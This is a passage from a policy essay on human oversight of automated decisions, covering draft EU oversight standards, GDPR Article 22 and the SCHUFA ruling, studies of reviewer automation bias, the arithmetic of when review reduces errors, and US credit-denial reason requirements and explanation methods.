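| 5.7.2–5.7.4 Disregard, override, reverse | Each function must work when an assessor tries it | The provider must describe each function |
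| 5.7.5 Safe state transition | The system must reach a safe state when stopped | The provider must define the safe state |

The clauses under 5.7 are the most likely grounds for failing a product, because the draft groups them under the title "functional requirements". They are also the easiest for an inspector to check without a standard. An assessor will probably look only at records for clauses 5.2.3 (selecting and documenting measures), 5.2.6 (reviewing oversight assignments) and 6 (instructions and technical documentation). For the remaining clauses in the table, an assessor might examine the product itself or only records.

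Some systems, such as a filter that blocks suspicious card payments in milliseconds, act too quickly for a person to step in. If clause 5.2.4 excuses their developers from real-time human oversight without requiring a substitute, a company could get around the law by making its product faster.

Clause 5.4.2 affects how duties are divided between vendor and bank. A firm limit on how much risk vendors may leave to the bank would force them to build more oversight into the product and rely less on instructions in the manual.

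The draft has a clause on remote biometric identification headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". The Act already requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the software had to withhold the match until both had confirmed it, this rule about the deployer's conduct would be built into the software, where an assessor could test it.

The JRC's brief provides criteria for judging the draft. The JRC wanted requirements for systems and products, to complement the existing ones for organisations. It thought it might be impossible to prescribe oversight measures for every AI system in advance, because these measures range from interface design to staff training. But it expected the standard to specify how providers select, implement and test their measures. It also expected the standard to lead to "verifiable outcomes", with criteria for testing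 whether oversight reduces risk and with people taking part in the tests where necessary. The JRC warned that a document containing only guidance cannot support the presumption. That probably rules out relying on ISO/IEC 42105, an international draft whose title, given in DIN's *Information technology* (2025), describes it as guidance for human oversight.

The outline of prEN 18229-3 starts from risk scenarios and then covers three kinds of measure: reviewing decisions afterward, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It may fall short on testing, since 5.5.2 is the only heading that mentions a test. Automation bias is one reason oversight fails, but an officer may also miss a wrong score because the screen omits the applicant's debts or because she has two minutes per file. Tests for such failures may appear under other headings. If they do not, a vendor could comply without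 finding out whether its oversight works as a whole.

### The draft on transparency

Less is public about Part 2, prEN 18229-2. Its abstract, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems, so the standard should contain at least some binding clauses. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, still described it as a draft in November 2026. Neither source describes individual clauses, so whether the draft has any that a product could fail is unclear.

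The JRC's expectations suggest the standard may lean toward disclosure. The JRC asked for tests of effectiveness for human oversight, but for transparency it asked that the standard define the information providers must supply, including information that helps deployers understand the outputs. This fits the lenient reading of Article 13, under which good documentation is enough.

Even a disclosure standard could include a test that a provider could fail, because the JRC also wanted the information to be understandable to its intended audience. An assessor could give loan officers the instructions and ten sample outputs, then ask what each output means and when they should distrust it. If most of them answered wrongly, the instructions would fail, however complete they were. Because this would test only whether the officers understand the outputs, a provider could pass with an opaque model.

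Logging, covered in Part 1, is easier to test because an assessor can trigger an event and check whether it was logged. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on which events to log and how to store and protect the logs. But the draft cites the risk management standard as a source of requirements, and that standard is also unfinished.

### Checklists or trials

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess oversight. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether someone has told them about their tendency to overtrust AI, and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override decisions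 accurately.

Checklists are familiar and cost little, but oversight can fail even when every answer is yes. Langer and colleagues add that a complete list is hard to write because there is always another possible item, such as how long a shift may last. Trials measure directly whether oversight works, but they require money and people trained in experimental methods. Their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled whether a provider must repeat them after each software update or change of staff.

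Existing practice relies heavily on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for verifying compliance from standards, audit manuals and research, and divides them into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, while five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. One of the oversight controls, confirming that a person can take over the system at any time, may well require the assessor to try taking over, which would make it partly a test. But none of the seven oversight methods measures how often overseers notice an error.

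Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would miss many of the worst cases. A bank with trained officers, a printed warning and a working override button would get a clear result even if its officers approved everything the model proposed. The system's logs would provide a better trigger. If officers had changed only 3 of the last 20,000 scores, either the model is very good or nobody is checking it, and a trial could determine which.

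Spain's AI supervisory agency has already recommended a simple version of such a trial. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) advises building a "forced error mode" into the system to test users' judgement and their possible overconfidence in the system. Customers could then use this mode to measure their own oversight. The recommendation is non-binding guidance pending the harmonised standards, so providers do not have to follow it.

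### What a trial could look like

Suppose the loan vendor recruits 20 loan officers and gives each of them 50 applications with the model's scores. In ten of each officer's applications, the vendor plants an indisputable mistake, such as a score that counts a repaid loan as unpaid. The trial contains 200 wrong scores and 800 correct ones. The vendor records what share of the wrong scores the officers catch (the detection rate) and what share of the correct scores they overrule (the false-override rate).

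Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If the officers caught 17 of 20, the rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. If they caught 170 of 200, the interval would run from about 79% to 90%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because one careless officer may miss several errors. Adding officers therefore reduces this uncertainty more than giving each officer more files.

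A pass mark has to cover the false-override rate as well as the detection rate, because when most scores are correct, even a low false-override rate can add more errors than the officers remove. If the model scores 10,000 real applications and gets 100 wrong, officers who catch 85% of the errors and overrule 5% of the correct scores will fix 85 decisions and spoil 495. The bank would end up with 510 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without the officers.

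To isolate automation bias, the vendor needs a comparison group that judges the same applications without seeing scores. If that group gets 10% of the planted files wrong, and officers who see the incorrect scores get 30% wrong, the scores account for the difference of 20 percentage points.

The trial will probably overstate how well the officers catch errors, since one score in five is wrong and they soon learn to look for mistakes. At a more realistic error rate of one in a hundred, the vendor would need 20,000 file reviews to include 200 errors. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take more than 3,300 hours, compared with 167 for the smaller trial. Planting errors in the officers' normal work over several months, as AESIA's forced error mode might allow, would take less extra work. The bank would have to cooperate and correct every planted error before it reached an applicant.

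Someone also has to set the pass mark. If vendors set it, they can pick a figure their products already meet, and the test becomes more paperwork. JTC 21 could instead set a minimum for every sector, such as requiring that people using the system make fewer serious errors than the system makes alone. The officers who spoiled 495 decisions would fail even this low standard.

A higher bar would have to differ by sector, because missing a tumour is worse than misjudging a loan. The Commission could set the bar for each sector through common specifications, which are binding acts that providers can use in place of harmonised standards. It has a better claim to decide this than a committee of technical experts, because the choice depends on how many wrongly refused applicants the public should tolerate.

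## Laws that require a human reviewer and what reviewers do

Lawmakers required human reviewers long before anyone drafted a test for those reviewers. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains.

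There are three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 is a process requirement, because it governs how a company reaches a decision and sets no standard for the model. A bank whose software refuses loans without an officer must qualify for one of the article's exceptions. But if an officer clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the bank can argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated, so neither the prohibition nor the safeguards apply.

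Data-protection authorities anticipated this problem. In 2018 their joint EU body told companies that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and the UK regulator later warned that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely rubber-stamps it. Ben Green collected such guidance in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) and found that no document defined "meaningful" precisely. Together, the documents suggested that reviewers should understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information, and have the competence and authority to disagree with the system.

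An inspector can read a reviewer's job description to check her authority and give her a short quiz to check her understanding. But the inspector can tell whether she weighed the whole file only by looking at her decisions. The regulators treated it as a warning sign if a reviewer agreed with the system too often.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a stricter standard in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It says oversight must tangibly improve outcomes to be effective. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is operating on its own. This is advice on good practice, not an interpretation of the law.

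### The SCHUFA ruling

The CJEU had already moved in this direction in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

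If SCHUFA was right, she could not have made anyone explain the score. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have had to give her this information because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given it to her because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score can itself be the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score itself significantly affects the applicant. SCHUFA's computers produce the score without human involvement, so Article 22 still applies even if a bank employee later signs the refusal. The GDPR then prohibits the scoring unless one of the exceptions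 applies.

Under the ruling, the lender's behaviour matters more than the presence of an employee. An inspector can use the lender's records to count how often its decisions depart from the score. But the CJEU set no threshold, and a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depends on the German court's factual finding about what banks do. A lender that wanted to avoid the ruling could tell its staff to overrule some refusals, whether or not those refusals were wrong.

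The case also involved a score from a separate company. A bank that buys a model and runs it on its own computers produces the score and makes the decision, so there is less risk that splitting the work between two firms will make the information unavailable. The main question for such a bank is still whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for children at risk of neglect. He sorted them by the role they give the human.

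| What the documents call for | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A nominal reviewer is enough |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a human make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override the wrong outputs |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines it, and its usual elements do not reliably help |

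All three approaches assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

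Part of the problem is that reviewing a decision can be harder than making it. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes.

Green's second argument is that a promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some. In his view, the court should have examined the tool's quality and asked whether any algorithm should influence a sentence.

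Oversight also shifts blame onto the people overseeing the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief responsible for choosing to use the system and the vendors responsible for selling it.

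### Institutional review and its critics

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the use is acceptable, how far the decision depends on individual judgement, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also have to run experiments, first with lay people and then with the kind of staff it employs, to show that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. Without this evidence, the agency would not be allowed to use the algorithm.

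In the second stage, the agency would publish the report and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking how staff use the system, because their use may change over time, as judges' use of risk scores has.

One objection is that reviewers do more than correct errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that a human reviewer also gives the law someone to hold responsible and brings empathy to the decision. In their example, a teacher learns that a failing student has been caring for siblings and extends a deadline. An experiment that measured only accuracy would not measure this benefit. Green does not propose removing people from decisions, but the burden of proof he favours should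 allow for such benefits. The point about responsibility is less convincing, because in Detroit the blame fell on people with little power over the choice of system.

Rejecting an algorithm may also leave a worse human process in place. Green cites evidence that some algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than officials do. He replies that agencies can reform in other ways. They may not do so, however, so a fair comparison would apply the same tests to the existing process as to the new system.

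The proposal is also hard to extend to private companies. A bank could run the experiments, but it has no city council to approve its loan model. A financial regulator could take on that role, though it would probably lack the staff to review every model.

Finally, some evidence favors reviewers. Green notes that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors. Experiments since his article give a better idea of when people can do this.

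### Recruiters who ignored good advice and doctors who followed bad advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then used the results to train AI systems that recommended applicants for jobs and loans.

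Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if they chose well. Some worked without AI, while others had either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

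Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often despite the warning. Those who worked alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They ignored much of its useful advice, and their choices still reflected some of its bias. Only a few euros were at stake, so people may behave differently at work. But in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

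Doctors have tended to make the opposite mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

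The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI. Every doctor had access to the AI, so the trial measures the damage from bad advice, not whether doctors would do better without AI.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

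These results make it hard to write a general rule about trust. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might have helped the doctors, but it would have made the recruiters ignore even more good advice.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Regulators often expect explanations to solve this problem. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 101 American radiologists, who each reviewed 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats produced no statistically significant gain.

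However, seeing the reasoning did not help radiologists catch errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists repeated the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they had seen the reasoning and 30.6% if they had seen the single diagnosis. Those shown the ranked list did much worse, giving its top answer 80% of the time.

Some of the overall gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong.

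*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that misleading AI answers often left doctors' diagnoses no better or made them worse. Showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, though the estimates are very imprecise. Explanations that make doctors compare may work better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes promising results from two experiments, with only 16 and 10 participants, that showed doctors either similar past cases or evidence both for and against a diagnosis.

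An AI assistant improved human review in a study of debt cases. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, so nobody on the debtor's side points out gaps in the file. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether such files met a list of requirements, with or without an assistant that cited the evidence. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. With it, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

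The most likely reason is that these reviewers could check the answer. If the assistant gives an address and cites a page, the reviewer can read the page. A radiologist can look at the scan again, although interpreting it takes judgement. A loan officer can check the facts that went into the score, such as the applicant's debts, but not the prediction, because nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay.

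Even a reviewer who benefits from AI may do no better than the AI alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to hurt when the AI was better than the person and to help otherwise.

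### The arithmetic of review

When a system is accurate, a reviewer can add more errors than she removes, because most of the decisions she reviews are already correct. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 200. If she also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 285 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 585.

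To find the break-even point, let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e), which means f/c < e/(1 − e).

If a system gets 5% of its decisions wrong, it makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors must overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct decisions. This limit falls quickly as the system's error rate falls.

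| System's error rate | Break-even ratio of *f* to *c* | Highest tolerable *f* if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.04% |

In practice, reviewers can fall far outside these limits. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers of yes-or-no decisions reversed outcomes at those rates, they would reduce errors only when the system was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. This comparison is rough because disagreeing with an output is easier than overturning a decision.

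The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are all loan refusals. The system's 500 errors are people who would have repaid, and the reviewer's 285 are loans that will default. Her review is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than 1.43 times as much harm as a bad loan. Applicants and banks will disagree about how the two harms compare, and a legislator who makes review compulsory is in effect deciding that the ratio is above 1.43.

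Review also works better where errors are concentrated. If the system can flag 1,000 decisions that contain 300 of its 500 errors, the same reviewer, checking only those, corrects 120 errors and introduces 21, so total errors fall from 500 to 401. The EDPS recommends design features that would support this, such as confidence scores and a mechanism that passes unclear cases to a person. But the other 9,000 people would then have no human reviewer. Article 22 prohibits that for significant decisions unless an exception applies, so a rule meant to protect each individual can prevent the arrangement that produces the fewest errors.

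### What a law can secure

A law can require a human reviewer to be present and give the reviewer authority. An inspector can confirm the reviewer's presence from staffing records and logs. According to the EDPS, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

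Reviewers need more than the formal power to override an AI system if overriding it is risky for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they process. A law could forbid employers from penalizing overrides, but an employer can discourage them in ways that leave no record.

Reviewers' time per case is easier to regulate, for example by limiting the number of cases per shift. A law can also require training, but the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and flawed advice still misled them. Practice on cases with known errors, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends, might help more than lectures.

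These measures give a reviewer the chance to detect errors, though a law cannot guarantee that she will. It can require a loan officer to read every file, but requiring her to notice every wrong score will not help if she believes the score is right. She also cannot see a bias that appears only across thousands of files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore describes a hiring system with several layers of oversight. Recruiters can set aside the AI's evaluation of one applicant, while other staff monitor the whole system and can stop the evaluations.

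A law can require organisations to measure how well reviewers detect errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both the errors the clinician fixed and the correct decisions that became wrong. If the right answer later becomes known, organisations can calculate both *c* and *f* from these records. If it does not, as with refused loans, they can plant errors to get an estimate. Recording an initial decision may also improve the review, since Green cites experiments in which people used AI advice better after first committing to their own answer.

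A regulator could then compare the results with the break-even ratio. If the reviewers fall short of it, the organisation should improve the system, stop using it, or give reviewers only the cases where they do better than the system. More reviewers doing the same job would only overturn more correct decisions.

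## Laws that require reasons for credit decisions

American law also protects refused borrowers by making lenders explain their decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a complete application has 30 days to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the lender's specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

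The duty to give reasons requires disclosure but doesn't regulate how a model is built. However, a lender can state its reasons accurately only if it can find out what produced the score. If some models make that impossible, this requirement could determine which models lenders use.

### What the notice must contain

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that under Regulation B, a lender cannot explain a credit decision simply by saying that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score.

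The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, explains the requirement in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender cannot leave out any principal reason. If a lender denies a loan because of the age of the applicant's car, it must give that reason in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

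The same rule applies to human decisions. If a loan officer refuses an application, the reasons must come from what she reviewed. If a model and an officer both play a part, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. Applicants can usually guess whether a higher or lower value would have helped when the model is simple, but they may guess wrong when it is complex.

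The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit is five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries into the applicant's credit report. These factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes behind the notices. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve their finances or correct errors in their records. A list of reasons can serve one purpose without serving the other.

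### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard is a table of points for facts about an applicant, which the lender adds up to get a total score. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scorecard. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either of these.

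Suppose the pass mark is 200 points and an applicant scores 155. The table compares his points with both averages, using invented figures.

| Factor | His points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Lost against just passed | Lost against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits used | 15 | 40 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Late payments | 20 | 35 | 55 | 15 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 38 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
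| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 31 | 33 | 6 | 8 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 22 | 32 | 2 | 12 |
| Income | 45 | 42 | 48 | −3 | 3 |
| Total | 155 | 208 | 263 | 53 | 108 |

The bank can lawfully send him either of two lists of four principal reasons, depending on whom it compares him with. If it compares him with people who only just passed, the reasons are card use, late payments, length of credit history and recent applications. Comparing him with all applicants moves late payments to the top and replaces recent applications with years in his job.

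Once the bank has chosen a reference group, the calculation is exact. A scorecard is additive, which means that the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each factor:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the applicant's value on factor i, and fᵢ gives the points for it. The points lost on each factor are the reference group's average points for that factor minus the applicant's own. These losses add up to the whole gap (53 or 108). If his card use had earned 40 points instead of 15, his score would have risen by 25, whatever else was in his file.

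Even with an exact list of reasons, he may not know what to do. He needs 45 more points, but reaching the "just passed" average on card use and late payments would gain him only 40. Reaching it on length of history as well would bring the gain to 48. The notice does not have to include the points, so he cannot work this out.

### Why a complex model has no single answer

Many lenders use models that are not additive. Boosted trees, for example, are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model adds up the trees' outputs, but a single tree can combine several factors, so its output can't be assigned to just one of them. Neural networks mix factors even more thoroughly.

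In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a model's score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score means higher risk. A short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to the score, but either one alone adds nothing. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. One applicant has all four problems, so he scores 9.5 higher than an approved reference profile with none of them.

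One way to divide up the 9.5 is to fix each problem in his file separately and see how far the score falls. Another is to start from the approved profile and add each problem separately. A third is the Shapley method from game theory. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each factor's changes over every possible order. The short history adds 0 in the half of the orders where it comes before the heavy card use, and 4 in the half where it comes after. Its average is therefore 2, and card use has the same average.

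| Factor | Fix only this problem | Add only this problem | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy card use | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

Only the Shapley figures add up to the real gap, which is the appeal of the version that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for adverse action notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair and colleagues, 2022). They present it as a method that works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. The bank later sought a patent for it.

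But a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, although fixing either the history or the card use would help the applicant more. If he had missed approval by 3.5, lowering his card use alone would have got him the loan, while fixing just one of the named problems would not have. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the card figure was a mistake in his records, the notice would give him no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but real models can use hundreds of facts.

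Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help the applicant does not always work. Suppose a model imposes a penalty if *either* of two problems is present, and the applicant has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason under this ranking.

The lender must also choose the reference profile. Nair and colleagues discuss several options and illustrate their method with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the cutoff, since applicants want to know why they did not qualify. The CFPB's first method for scorecards also uses a reference close to the cutoff.

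SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, typically averages over many background applicants instead of using one reference profile, so its results depend on which applicants are chosen. LIME, another common method, generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Suppose "heavy" card use means more than 80% of the limit and the applicant uses 95%. If the generated values are all between 90% and 100%, the score never changes and card use gets no weight. If they go down to 50%, card use may become a main reason, even though the model is the same. A lender could defend either range.

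### When a plausible reason is the wrong one

An applicant who has missed payments will likely believe he was denied a loan because of them, but he cannot find out whether they had much effect on the model's decision. This matters most for the law's first purpose, because a lender that discriminates could name an innocent factor that is true of the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research warning that the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations lets companies choose ones that are hard to contest.

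An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved. Someone with access to the model can test this, but common tests conflict. A sufficiency test keeps only the factors named in the explanation and checks whether the output stays the same, while a comprehensiveness test removes them and checks whether the output changes.

Suppose a model refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a missed mortgage payment, and an applicant has both. A notice that names only the bankruptcy passes the sufficiency test, because the bankruptcy alone leads to refusal. But it fails the comprehensiveness test, because without the bankruptcy the model would still refuse him because of the missed payment. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They conclude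 that the choice of test must be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation. An examiner could check a lender's reasons against the model, but the regulator would first have to specify which test to use.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study conducted with the research organisation FinRegLab, compared explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools. The companies applied their tools to the same four lending models: a logistic regression (an additive model), boosted trees, a small neural network, and a larger one that used hundreds of facts about each borrower. The data came from a representative sample of American credit records from 2009 to 2017. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

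The researchers assessed whether each tool found factors that really affected the model's output, whether different tools found the same factors, and whether the results were useful for tasks such as advising an applicant who was refused credit. Some tools found relevant information for notices, discrimination testing and risk management. But no tool was best at every task, and the results depended partly on how people chose to set up and use the tools.

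This is encouraging for lenders despite the conflicting tests, because it means complex models can be at least partly explained. But buying an explanation tool does not guarantee that a lender's notices are accurate. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, and both companies have a stake in how regulators treat lending models.

### The CFPB's two circulars

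According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the CFPB told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. On this reading, the duty to disclose reasons also requires lenders to use models for which they can identify the principal reasons behind a decision.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit, and lenders had been ticking the nearest one. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the CFPB responded in Circular 2023-03 that lenders using AI often cannot rely on this checklist. If a model rejects an applicant because of a pattern in his bank withdrawals, for example, "insufficient income" is not the reason, even if it is the closest box on the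 form.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final".

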